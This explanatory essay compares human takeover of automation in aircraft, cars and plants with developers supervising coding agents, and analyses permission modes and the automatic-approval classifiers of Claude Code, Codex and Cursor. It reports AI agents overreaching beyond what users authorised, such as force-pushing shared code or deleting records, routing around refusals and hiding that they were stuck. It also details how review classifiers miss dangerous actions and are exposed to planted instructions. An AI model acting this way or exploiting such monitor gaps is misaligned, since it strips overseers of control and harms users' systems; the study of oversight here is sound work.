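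For larger systems, a computer can do the checking. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews the use of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system has or lacks a given property. But the proof applies only to the model, and the user is hard to model accurately. The pilots in Mauro and colleagues' study explained the same event in such varied ways that no single user model would have represented them all.

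### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced A320 captain who, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, had only 33 hours on the 777. The other pilot had 3,200 hours on it and was supervising a trainee for the first time. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives the sequence of events.

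The aircraft was too high as it approached the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the system began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor an observer in the cockpit noticed the change.

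The pilot's own action had thus transferred responsibility for the speed from the machine to the pilot. HOLD mode was meant to make temporary power changes easier. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle before they could adjust the power, but an autothrottle with this mode gives up control when it senses the pilot moving the levers. The pilot flying did not understand this feature and expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed.

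At first the mistake would have been hard to see. The aircraft was flying too fast, so the engines would probably have been at idle even if the autothrottle had been controlling the speed. At 500 feet, the speed reached the correct 137 knots and kept falling. From then on, an autothrottle controlling the speed would have added power. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the required 700, and Asiana's procedures called for the crew to abandon the landing. At about 200 feet, the crew recognised that they were low and slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

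The pilot flying could have exposed the error by announcing the selection of flight level change, but did not, and the other pilot was probably busy with the flaps. The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. If both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The supervising pilot roughly followed an informal Asiana practice of turning both off and then one back on, but the two were never off together.

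Others besides the pilot flying had misunderstood the system. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that board member Robert Sumwalt described some of the evidence at the NTSB's hearing. The pilot's ground instructor had seen the autothrottle not maintain speed three times and still did not understand why. A government test pilot who flew the Boeing 787, which has a similar system, had not understood the feature either. According to AIN, Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on its large aircraft since the early 1980s. This long service suggests that the feature seldom led to disaster. It does not show that pilots understood the feature, because the gaps in understanding that Sarter and Woods found also caused little trouble on ordinary flights.

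The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling of the descent, their unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the automation, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. For a while, the pilot flying could have added power in time, but did not know that the pilots now had to control the speed. They could still read the airspeed indicator without understanding HOLD. The pilots therefore had less control than having their hands on the levers would suggest, but more than if the instruments had failed.

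### From cockpits to software agents

The cockpit studies measured pilots, so they support only an analogy with people who supervise software agents. There is some reason to expect the mechanism to carry over. Andre and Degani found it in an ordinary car and argue that mode errors do not depend on a device's complexity or purpose. Woods and Sarter saw the same patterns among doctors using computerised equipment in critical care. The percentages may not carry over, because they depend on the particular aircraft, training and test questions.

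A coding agent's mode can change in several ways. The most visible is a change of setting, as when the developer in the earlier invented case turned on automatic approval at 21:25. After that, typing "clean up the old data" could start a series of deletions, whereas before it would have triggered a permission request.

Remembered permissions are closer to Degani's cruise control, because a saved rule has no visible effect until the situation that triggers it comes up again. Suppose a developer tells an agent to always allow a certain test script. A week later, a colleague changes the script so that it also resets a database. The developer, who has forgotten the permission, expects a prompt, but the agent runs the script without asking.

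A fallback is a change that software makes on its own when its normal method fails. For example, an agent that loses its connection to a protected test environment might continue on the developer's own computer. If the only notice is a line in a long log, the developer has to spot it, much as a pilot has to spot a new label on a display.

Supervising a software agent also differs from flying an aircraft. A pilot is trained to check the modes and sits in front of them, while a developer may have left the room. An aircraft must keep flying while its crew work out what is happening, but a software agent can often stop and wait. Degani's method should work well for an agent's permission rules, which are fixed and can be listed. It is harder to apply to the choices a language model makes within those rules, because the same instruction in the same mode may lead to different actions.

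In Trinh and colleagues' tests, a model sometimes submitted work without warning that it was stuck. This gives some direct evidence about feedback from agents, but the experiment did not test whether people knew which mode an agent was in.

Sarter and Woods object to testing awareness in cockpits by interrupting people with questions, because a question tells them what to pay attention to. They prefer to build in an event to which an aware operator would respond. To test whether a developer knows which actions a coding agent can take without approval, researchers could plant an old permission that covers a harmful command, give the developer a task that leads to the command, and see whether the developer removes the permission before the agent uses it.

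## Being able to take over

A person may know that control has passed to them and still be unable to use it. Someone who has only watched a machine work for months may have lost the skill to do the work themselves. A driver who has just looked up from a book can reach the steering wheel but doesn't yet know what is happening on the road.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in industrial plants where people supervise automatic controls. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation can make this remaining work harder.

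People may be unable to take over partly because skills fade without use. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots, makes the output swing around the target, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Control usually passes from the machine to the operator when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

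Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to form predictions and plans, which they could not have done from a glance at the dials. An operator who has to act immediately after a sudden failure has minimal information to go on.

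Operators cannot monitor a system constantly, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, which leaves the operator to judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called such a job "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities it requires.

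Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure causes harm. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a person can shut it down. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators can keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

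### Losing track while the machine works

Situation awareness is researchers' term for an operator's understanding of what is going on. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. People who only supervise a task may lose all three, partly because they process information passively and get different feedback than they would if they were doing the task themselves. Endsley compared ten levels of automation and found that people recovered most slowly from a failure when they could queue tasks in advance.

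Endsley also describes a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with an R. They entered R into the flight computer, where it stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. More than a minute later they noticed that they were off course, and they spent several minutes working out why. They took over and corrected this error by turning back, but they kept descending throughout. They knew their altitude, but Endsley found no indication that they knew how close the ground was.

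### Measuring a takeover

Car researchers have studied takeovers in far more detail. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then sounds an alarm because, for example, a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. The time budget is the time from the alarm until the car would reach the obstacle or some other limit of the system.

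Researchers may record when the driver looks at the road, when their hands reach the wheel and when they first act. Takeover time usually means the time to the first action, which many experiments define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. Other measures describe the quality of the manoeuvre, such as how hard the driver braked, how close the car came to a collision and whether it hit anything.

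*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times for different groups and conditions. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. Individual drivers varied more widely, because the standard deviation only measures differences between the means.

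Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were 1 second faster the second time they took over. In a few studies, they responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual alert alone. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they were given more time. The highest mean takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no need to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on motivation as well as ability, and a short takeover time can be a sign that the situation was dangerous.

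The average of 2.72 seconds probably makes drivers look faster than they are. The original studies' means exclude drivers who never reacted. Most experiments also tested each person more than once, and practice makes people faster. Only five of the studies used a real car, and tests in real cars have limitations too. The participants in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* were young, experienced and attentive, so the paper treats its times as reference values on the short side.

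*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in non-emergency conditions while either watching the system or reading a newspaper. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the full range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

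### Reacting and understanding

It is easier for drivers to put their hands back on the wheel than to take over well. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a more demanding distraction did not make drivers slower to do so, but did make their takeover worse.

Their own experiment required drivers to understand the traffic. Each volunteer read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and after three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot. The driver could change lanes between the two cars, slow down and change lanes behind them, or brake to a stop.

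Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed. Most of them hit the first of the faster cars, which they had missed or misjudged when they steered to avoid the obstacle. Of the 63 who did not crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes, which gave them more time to look.

Afterwards, the volunteers marked on a diagram which vehicles had been around them and how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a crash scored modestly higher, but crashing may itself have affected what people remembered. The researchers had chosen a scenario they expected about half the drivers to fail, so the share who crashed is not an estimate of how often takeovers end in a crash.

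*Automation Expectation Mismatch (2018)* reports a starker case, in which drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object, although they had received instructions about the system's limits or reminders to supervise it. They saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

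Takeover time may not reflect a driver's understanding of the situation at all. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* found that drivers with better situation awareness switched modes and looked at the road sooner. But situation awareness explained little about when they first acted deliberately beyond what their spare mental capacity already explained.

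A driver also needs time after taking control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested 57 drivers in nine takeovers each, always with a time budget of 7 seconds. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. Safety and comfort were best when about 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver had consciously taken control. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to do so, which left only 4.28 seconds.

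### Why the average is the wrong limit

Many drivers take over a little faster than average, but a few take much longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and warn that a time budget based on the mean can leave slower drivers too little time to avoid a hazard. In one experiment they list, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

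Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for reaction times, with a mean of 3.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds. The median is then 3.6 / √(1 + (1.8/3.6)²), or about 3.2 seconds. Suppose also that a driver needs at least 3 seconds after the first action to get round the obstacle.

| Time budget | Latest safe first action | Drivers in 1,000 who act too late |
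|---|---|---|
| 6.6 seconds (the mean plus 3) | 3.6 seconds | 407 |
| 7 seconds | 4 seconds | 323 |
| 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 50 |
| 13 seconds | 10 seconds | 8 |

A designer who gave drivers only the average time needed to take over would leave about two in five without enough time. The table overstates the danger of short time budgets, because drivers in the experiment did not have to take over urgently, and drivers respond faster when they must. But they also brake and steer more violently when they hurry.

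The table also leaves out anyone who never responds. If 10 drivers in 1,000 are asleep, the last row rises from 8 to 18, and no warning time, however long, can bring it below 10. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that real crashes may come from extreme cases that their averages cannot predict. If the warning is longer, drivers may also dismiss the early request as a false alarm. A fixed warning time, including a legal minimum, therefore can't guarantee that a particular driver is ready, so the car still needs a safe way to stop by itself.

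### Returning to a long agent session

When a coding agent calls a developer back after an hour, the developer is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to people who monitor AI agents. Like the comparison with cockpits, this is only an analogy, and drivers' takeover times don't indicate how long a developer needs.

The analogy does suggest why taking over takes time. A full log is the developer's equivalent of the dials, but it may not show which options the agent rejected, what it assumed or which later steps depend on the command it now proposes to run. A developer who was away has to reconstruct this information, much of which they would remember if they had done the work themselves.

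In the earlier invented case, the developer left at 21:25 and the approval request arrived at 22:10. If the agent had taken 200 actions in those 45 minutes, spending ten seconds reading about each would have taken more than half an hour. The developer answered in eight seconds. Like a driver's takeover time, that figure measures how long the person took to first act, not whether they understood the situation.

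The developer may also have been busy with something else. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the variety of drivers' other tasks and how often they switched between them affected how they took over. Someone who answers an agent's request during dinner or between other jobs may not be comparable to someone waiting for it at a desk.

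If an agent can stop safely, it should wait for as long as the developer needs, following Bainbridge's rule for plants that are cheap to shut down. Waiting doesn't work if stopping would leave a database half changed, or if a subagent keeps running while its parent waits.

### A test for control at a handover

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and can influence what happens. The paper warns that if either is missing, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the ability.

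A practical test of whether someone can take over is whether they have the information, means and time that make up control, as well as authority. Authority matters because someone able to intervene may hold back if they lack permission.

| Part | Question | The developer at 22:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the person know what will happen and what it will affect, or can they find out? | Unclear. The crucial fact was that another team owned the records. |
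| Means | Can they stop, change or reverse the action from where they are? | In part. They could refuse by phone, but perhaps could not inspect the database or stop the subagent. |
| Time | Is there enough time to understand the situation and act before harm occurs? | This depends on how long the request would have waited. |
| Authority | Do they have permission to make this decision? | Yes, for answering the request. They may have had no permission to delete another team's records. |

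The parts of being able to take over depend on one another. If the developer had a laptop in the next room and the request would have waited until morning, they could have found the missing information and chose not to look for it. If the request would have expired after a minute, the laptop would have been little use.

If refusing the command was safe and the developer knew they did not understand it, they had enough control to prevent the deletion. Driving differs because doing nothing may cause the crash. But the developer had already approved a plan to clean up old data, and a command that appeared to belong to that plan would have given them no reason to refuse. Similarly, the drivers who hit an object they were looking at had no cue that they needed to act at that moment.

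## Permissions and approvals in coding agents

A developer and a coding agent may pass control back and forth dozens of times in an evening, and the agent's maker has designed how they do so. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has permission modes that determine what it can do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six of them.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | What happens to other actions |
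|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | The developer decides on each one |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in the project folder | The developer decides on each one |
| Plan | Read files and explore | The agent cannot normally edit files until the developer approves a plan |
| Auto | Read files and edit them in the project folder | A second model decides |
| Don't ask | Read files and do whatever saved rules allow | The program refuses them |
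| Bypass | Almost everything | A few still bring up a prompt or a refusal |

### How control moves during a session

A permission prompt asks the developer to approve one action, often a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Refusing blocks that action, but the agent can still pursue the same goal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route complied with the refusals.

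In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes what to do. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a menu then lets the developer approve the plan and turn on automatic approval, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes. One choice can therefore settle both what the agent will do and who will check it. Pressing Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but while this menu is open it approves the plan. Pilots had trouble with inputs whose effect similarly depended on the mode.

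Developers can also save rules that allow certain actions, block them or require approval for them. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do. Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

Saved rules are often broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and the nearly as permissive rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. Claude Code sets these broad rules aside in auto mode and restores them afterwards. A developer who leaves auto mode to check commands personally may not realise that an old rule now lets the agent run any Python program unchecked.

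Bypass mode skips nearly every prompt and check, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. The first time someone uses it, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. The dialog doesn't appear in later sessions. Accepting responsibility gives the user no extra information, means or time to control what the agent does. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

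Developers can take control back by interrupting the agent, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' survey respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped it when necessary. The program can also return a decision to the developer. For example, if the agent tries to delete the user's home directory in auto or bypass mode, the program shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, the program refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work. Electric Elves also had a time limit, but its agents acted on their own when the user didn't respond.

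### Anthropic's automatic approval

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, as *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. It became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans in August. By November it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. Many new users therefore hand over routine approvals without choosing to. A notice about this appears once in the terminal.

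Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match a user's narrow rules.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the starting of subagents.

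The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may reverse the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot get an action approved by arguing for it, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. However, without the tool output, the classifier can lack context it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

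Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Users can lift some blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they must name both the action and what makes it dangerous. They can also set limits, such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send code to the shared server. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. A saved rule that refuses the action is not lost this way.

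When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets approval prompts again. Approving the prompted action also turns automatic approval back on. In March, an unattended run would stop at this point, but by November the program refused the action and let the agent keep working.

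Anthropic's documentation suggests that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. But they can also mean the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. A prompt that follows three blocks therefore deserves more attention than an ordinary one, even if most such prompts are harmless.

### Why the classifier misses dangerous actions

Anthropic published error rates for the March 2026 version. A miss is a dangerous action that the classifier allows, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks.

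| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

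The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only overreach that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it cannot be used to assess how the classifier handles overreach that goes unnoticed.

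In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. The agent then tried to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

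The invented case from earlier raises the same difficulty. Whether the plan approved at 21:20 covered a particular deletion depends on what the developer meant, and a reviewer could read the whole plan and still have to guess. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and also found that it missed some overreaching actions.

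Anthropic has since changed the classifier and given it more information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the changes reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than the 52 real actions, so the result does not show whether the classifier has become better at judging consent.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who bypassed all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action.

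### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. By default it has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent must ask before it does anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional setting that sends these requests to a separate reviewing agent. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* explains a feature of the same name in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, where it is the default for new users.

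| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Those not covered by a rule or exemption | Those that would leave the sandbox or otherwise need approval | Mostly those not covered by a rule or sandbox |
| What the reviewer can see | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and its tools' output | The action in context, plus files it chooses to read |
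| When blocks continue | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Codex stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Some blocks lead to a question for the user |

A reviewer with more information can make better decisions but is easier to mislead. Cursor's reviewer can open a script to find out what it does before the agent runs it. In the invented case, a database query might have shown that another team owned the records. Codex's reviewer could have seen that result, while Claude Code's classifier would have seen only the query and the deletion. But query results can contain text an attacker wrote to influence the reviewer.

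*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex's version performed inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found another way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions.

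Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures do not show which product is safest, because each company chose its own test cases and each reviewer receives a different mix of actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to directly compare how well coding agents resist planted instructions. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each model through text the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer. The Claude models' resistance therefore came almost entirely from the models themselves, and the test shows little about how much auto mode's classifier added.

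### How carefully people answer prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. Users rejected 39% of plans.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of requests because most were harmless. Rejecting a plan also often means something different from refusing a command, since a developer may choose "keep planning" to add a feature or try a different method, even if the plan seems safe.

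The contrast still suggests that people engage more with plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while the usual one-line command gives them very little. Even someone who reads the command may not learn what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. In one case, the prompt showed a command to run a routine-looking setup script, but the danger was inside the script.

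Some developers also report paying less attention over time. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful with experience. One interviewee found the requests all similar and "stopped caring". However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so someone who approves routine commands without reading them may still examine a risky one. These are self-reports, and people may overestimate how careful they are.

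### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic's August announcement describes an experiment on this question. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

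The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from a tester as well as the classifier would have made little difference. Testers would have stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught about 5% of the classifier's misses, compared with 13.6% of all the commands.

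Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach the later prompts.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic designed the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented, so its 89% result does not replace the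 March finding that it missed 17%.

Yan (2026) found that people can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

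Those participants had only 18 decisions to make, all with plain-language descriptions, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The difference between 59.6% and 13.6% shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention, but because the tests differed in several ways, it doesn't show how much clearer prompts alone would help.

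Automatic review did not help in Yan's experiment when it left the final decision to a person. In another group, a model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants for a decision, and they blocked 53.9% of them on average. Claude Code's classifier instead blocks the action and makes the agent look for another approach, so the outcome depends less on the person's attention.

Another group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81.4% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. Yan had recruited some of this group separately, so assignment was not fully random, but the result suggests that letting people write the rules does not by itself improve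 protection, especially if they use the rules to postpone decisions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm rated 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

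Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work, but the sessions were not a random sample. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 manual and 2,625 automatic sessions. These included every session that caused serious harm, 63 in each mode, and the rest were harmless. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, so auto mode would look safer even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. The bias could equally favor manual mode. Users also chose their own modes and may have picked manual approval for riskier work.

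The experiment and the flagged sessions have different weaknesses, but their results agree, so the classifier probably catches more of the obvious dangers than a typical person clicking through prompts. Neither compares it with an attentive developer who knows the system, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

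People who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined how people's habits changed with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

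Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if something goes wrong. This moves the user's control from before an action to during or after it. Stepping in works well for a bad edit that the user can undo, but it may come too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

People also prevent harm less often than they interrupt. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The figures predate auto mode, so they describe people who had chosen to stop approving each action, not those who now have automatic approval by default.

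### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tried to measure directly how users and Claude divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

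On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about 10 actions per user message, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions.

These shares count decisions without weighing their consequences, so choosing a filename can count as much as choosing which database to change. They also depend on how the model interpreted the conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that such classifications are hard to check. The study suggests that most users set the direction and leave the details to the agent, but a serious mistake can be in the details. In the invented case, the developer decided to remove old data, and the agent chose a command that deleted live records.

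### What an approval shows

When an action has run, a log may show only that it had permission. That permission can come from very different decisions.

| Why the action ran | What the developer decided | What the permission leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approved a prompt | To allow the action on the screen | Whether they read and understood it |
| A saved rule allowed it | To allow a type of action, perhaps months earlier | Whether they foresaw this use |
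| The classifier allowed it | The task, and perhaps the mode | Whether the task covered this action |
| Bypass mode was on | To let the agent work without checks | Which actions they expected |

In each case the developer, or whoever set up the session, had some influence over what happened. Only in the first case did a person consider the particular action, and the agent had usually chosen it. The person could accept or refuse the proposal but may not have known the alternatives. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action shown on the screen may not be the one that runs, a problem researchers call approval laundering.

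Repeated approvals are also weak evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that they may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, and say a program should not treat them as a request to approve similar actions in future. But an approval can also be a real decision to widen the task. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people who approved actions one by one let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many of them may have thought the call was a good idea.

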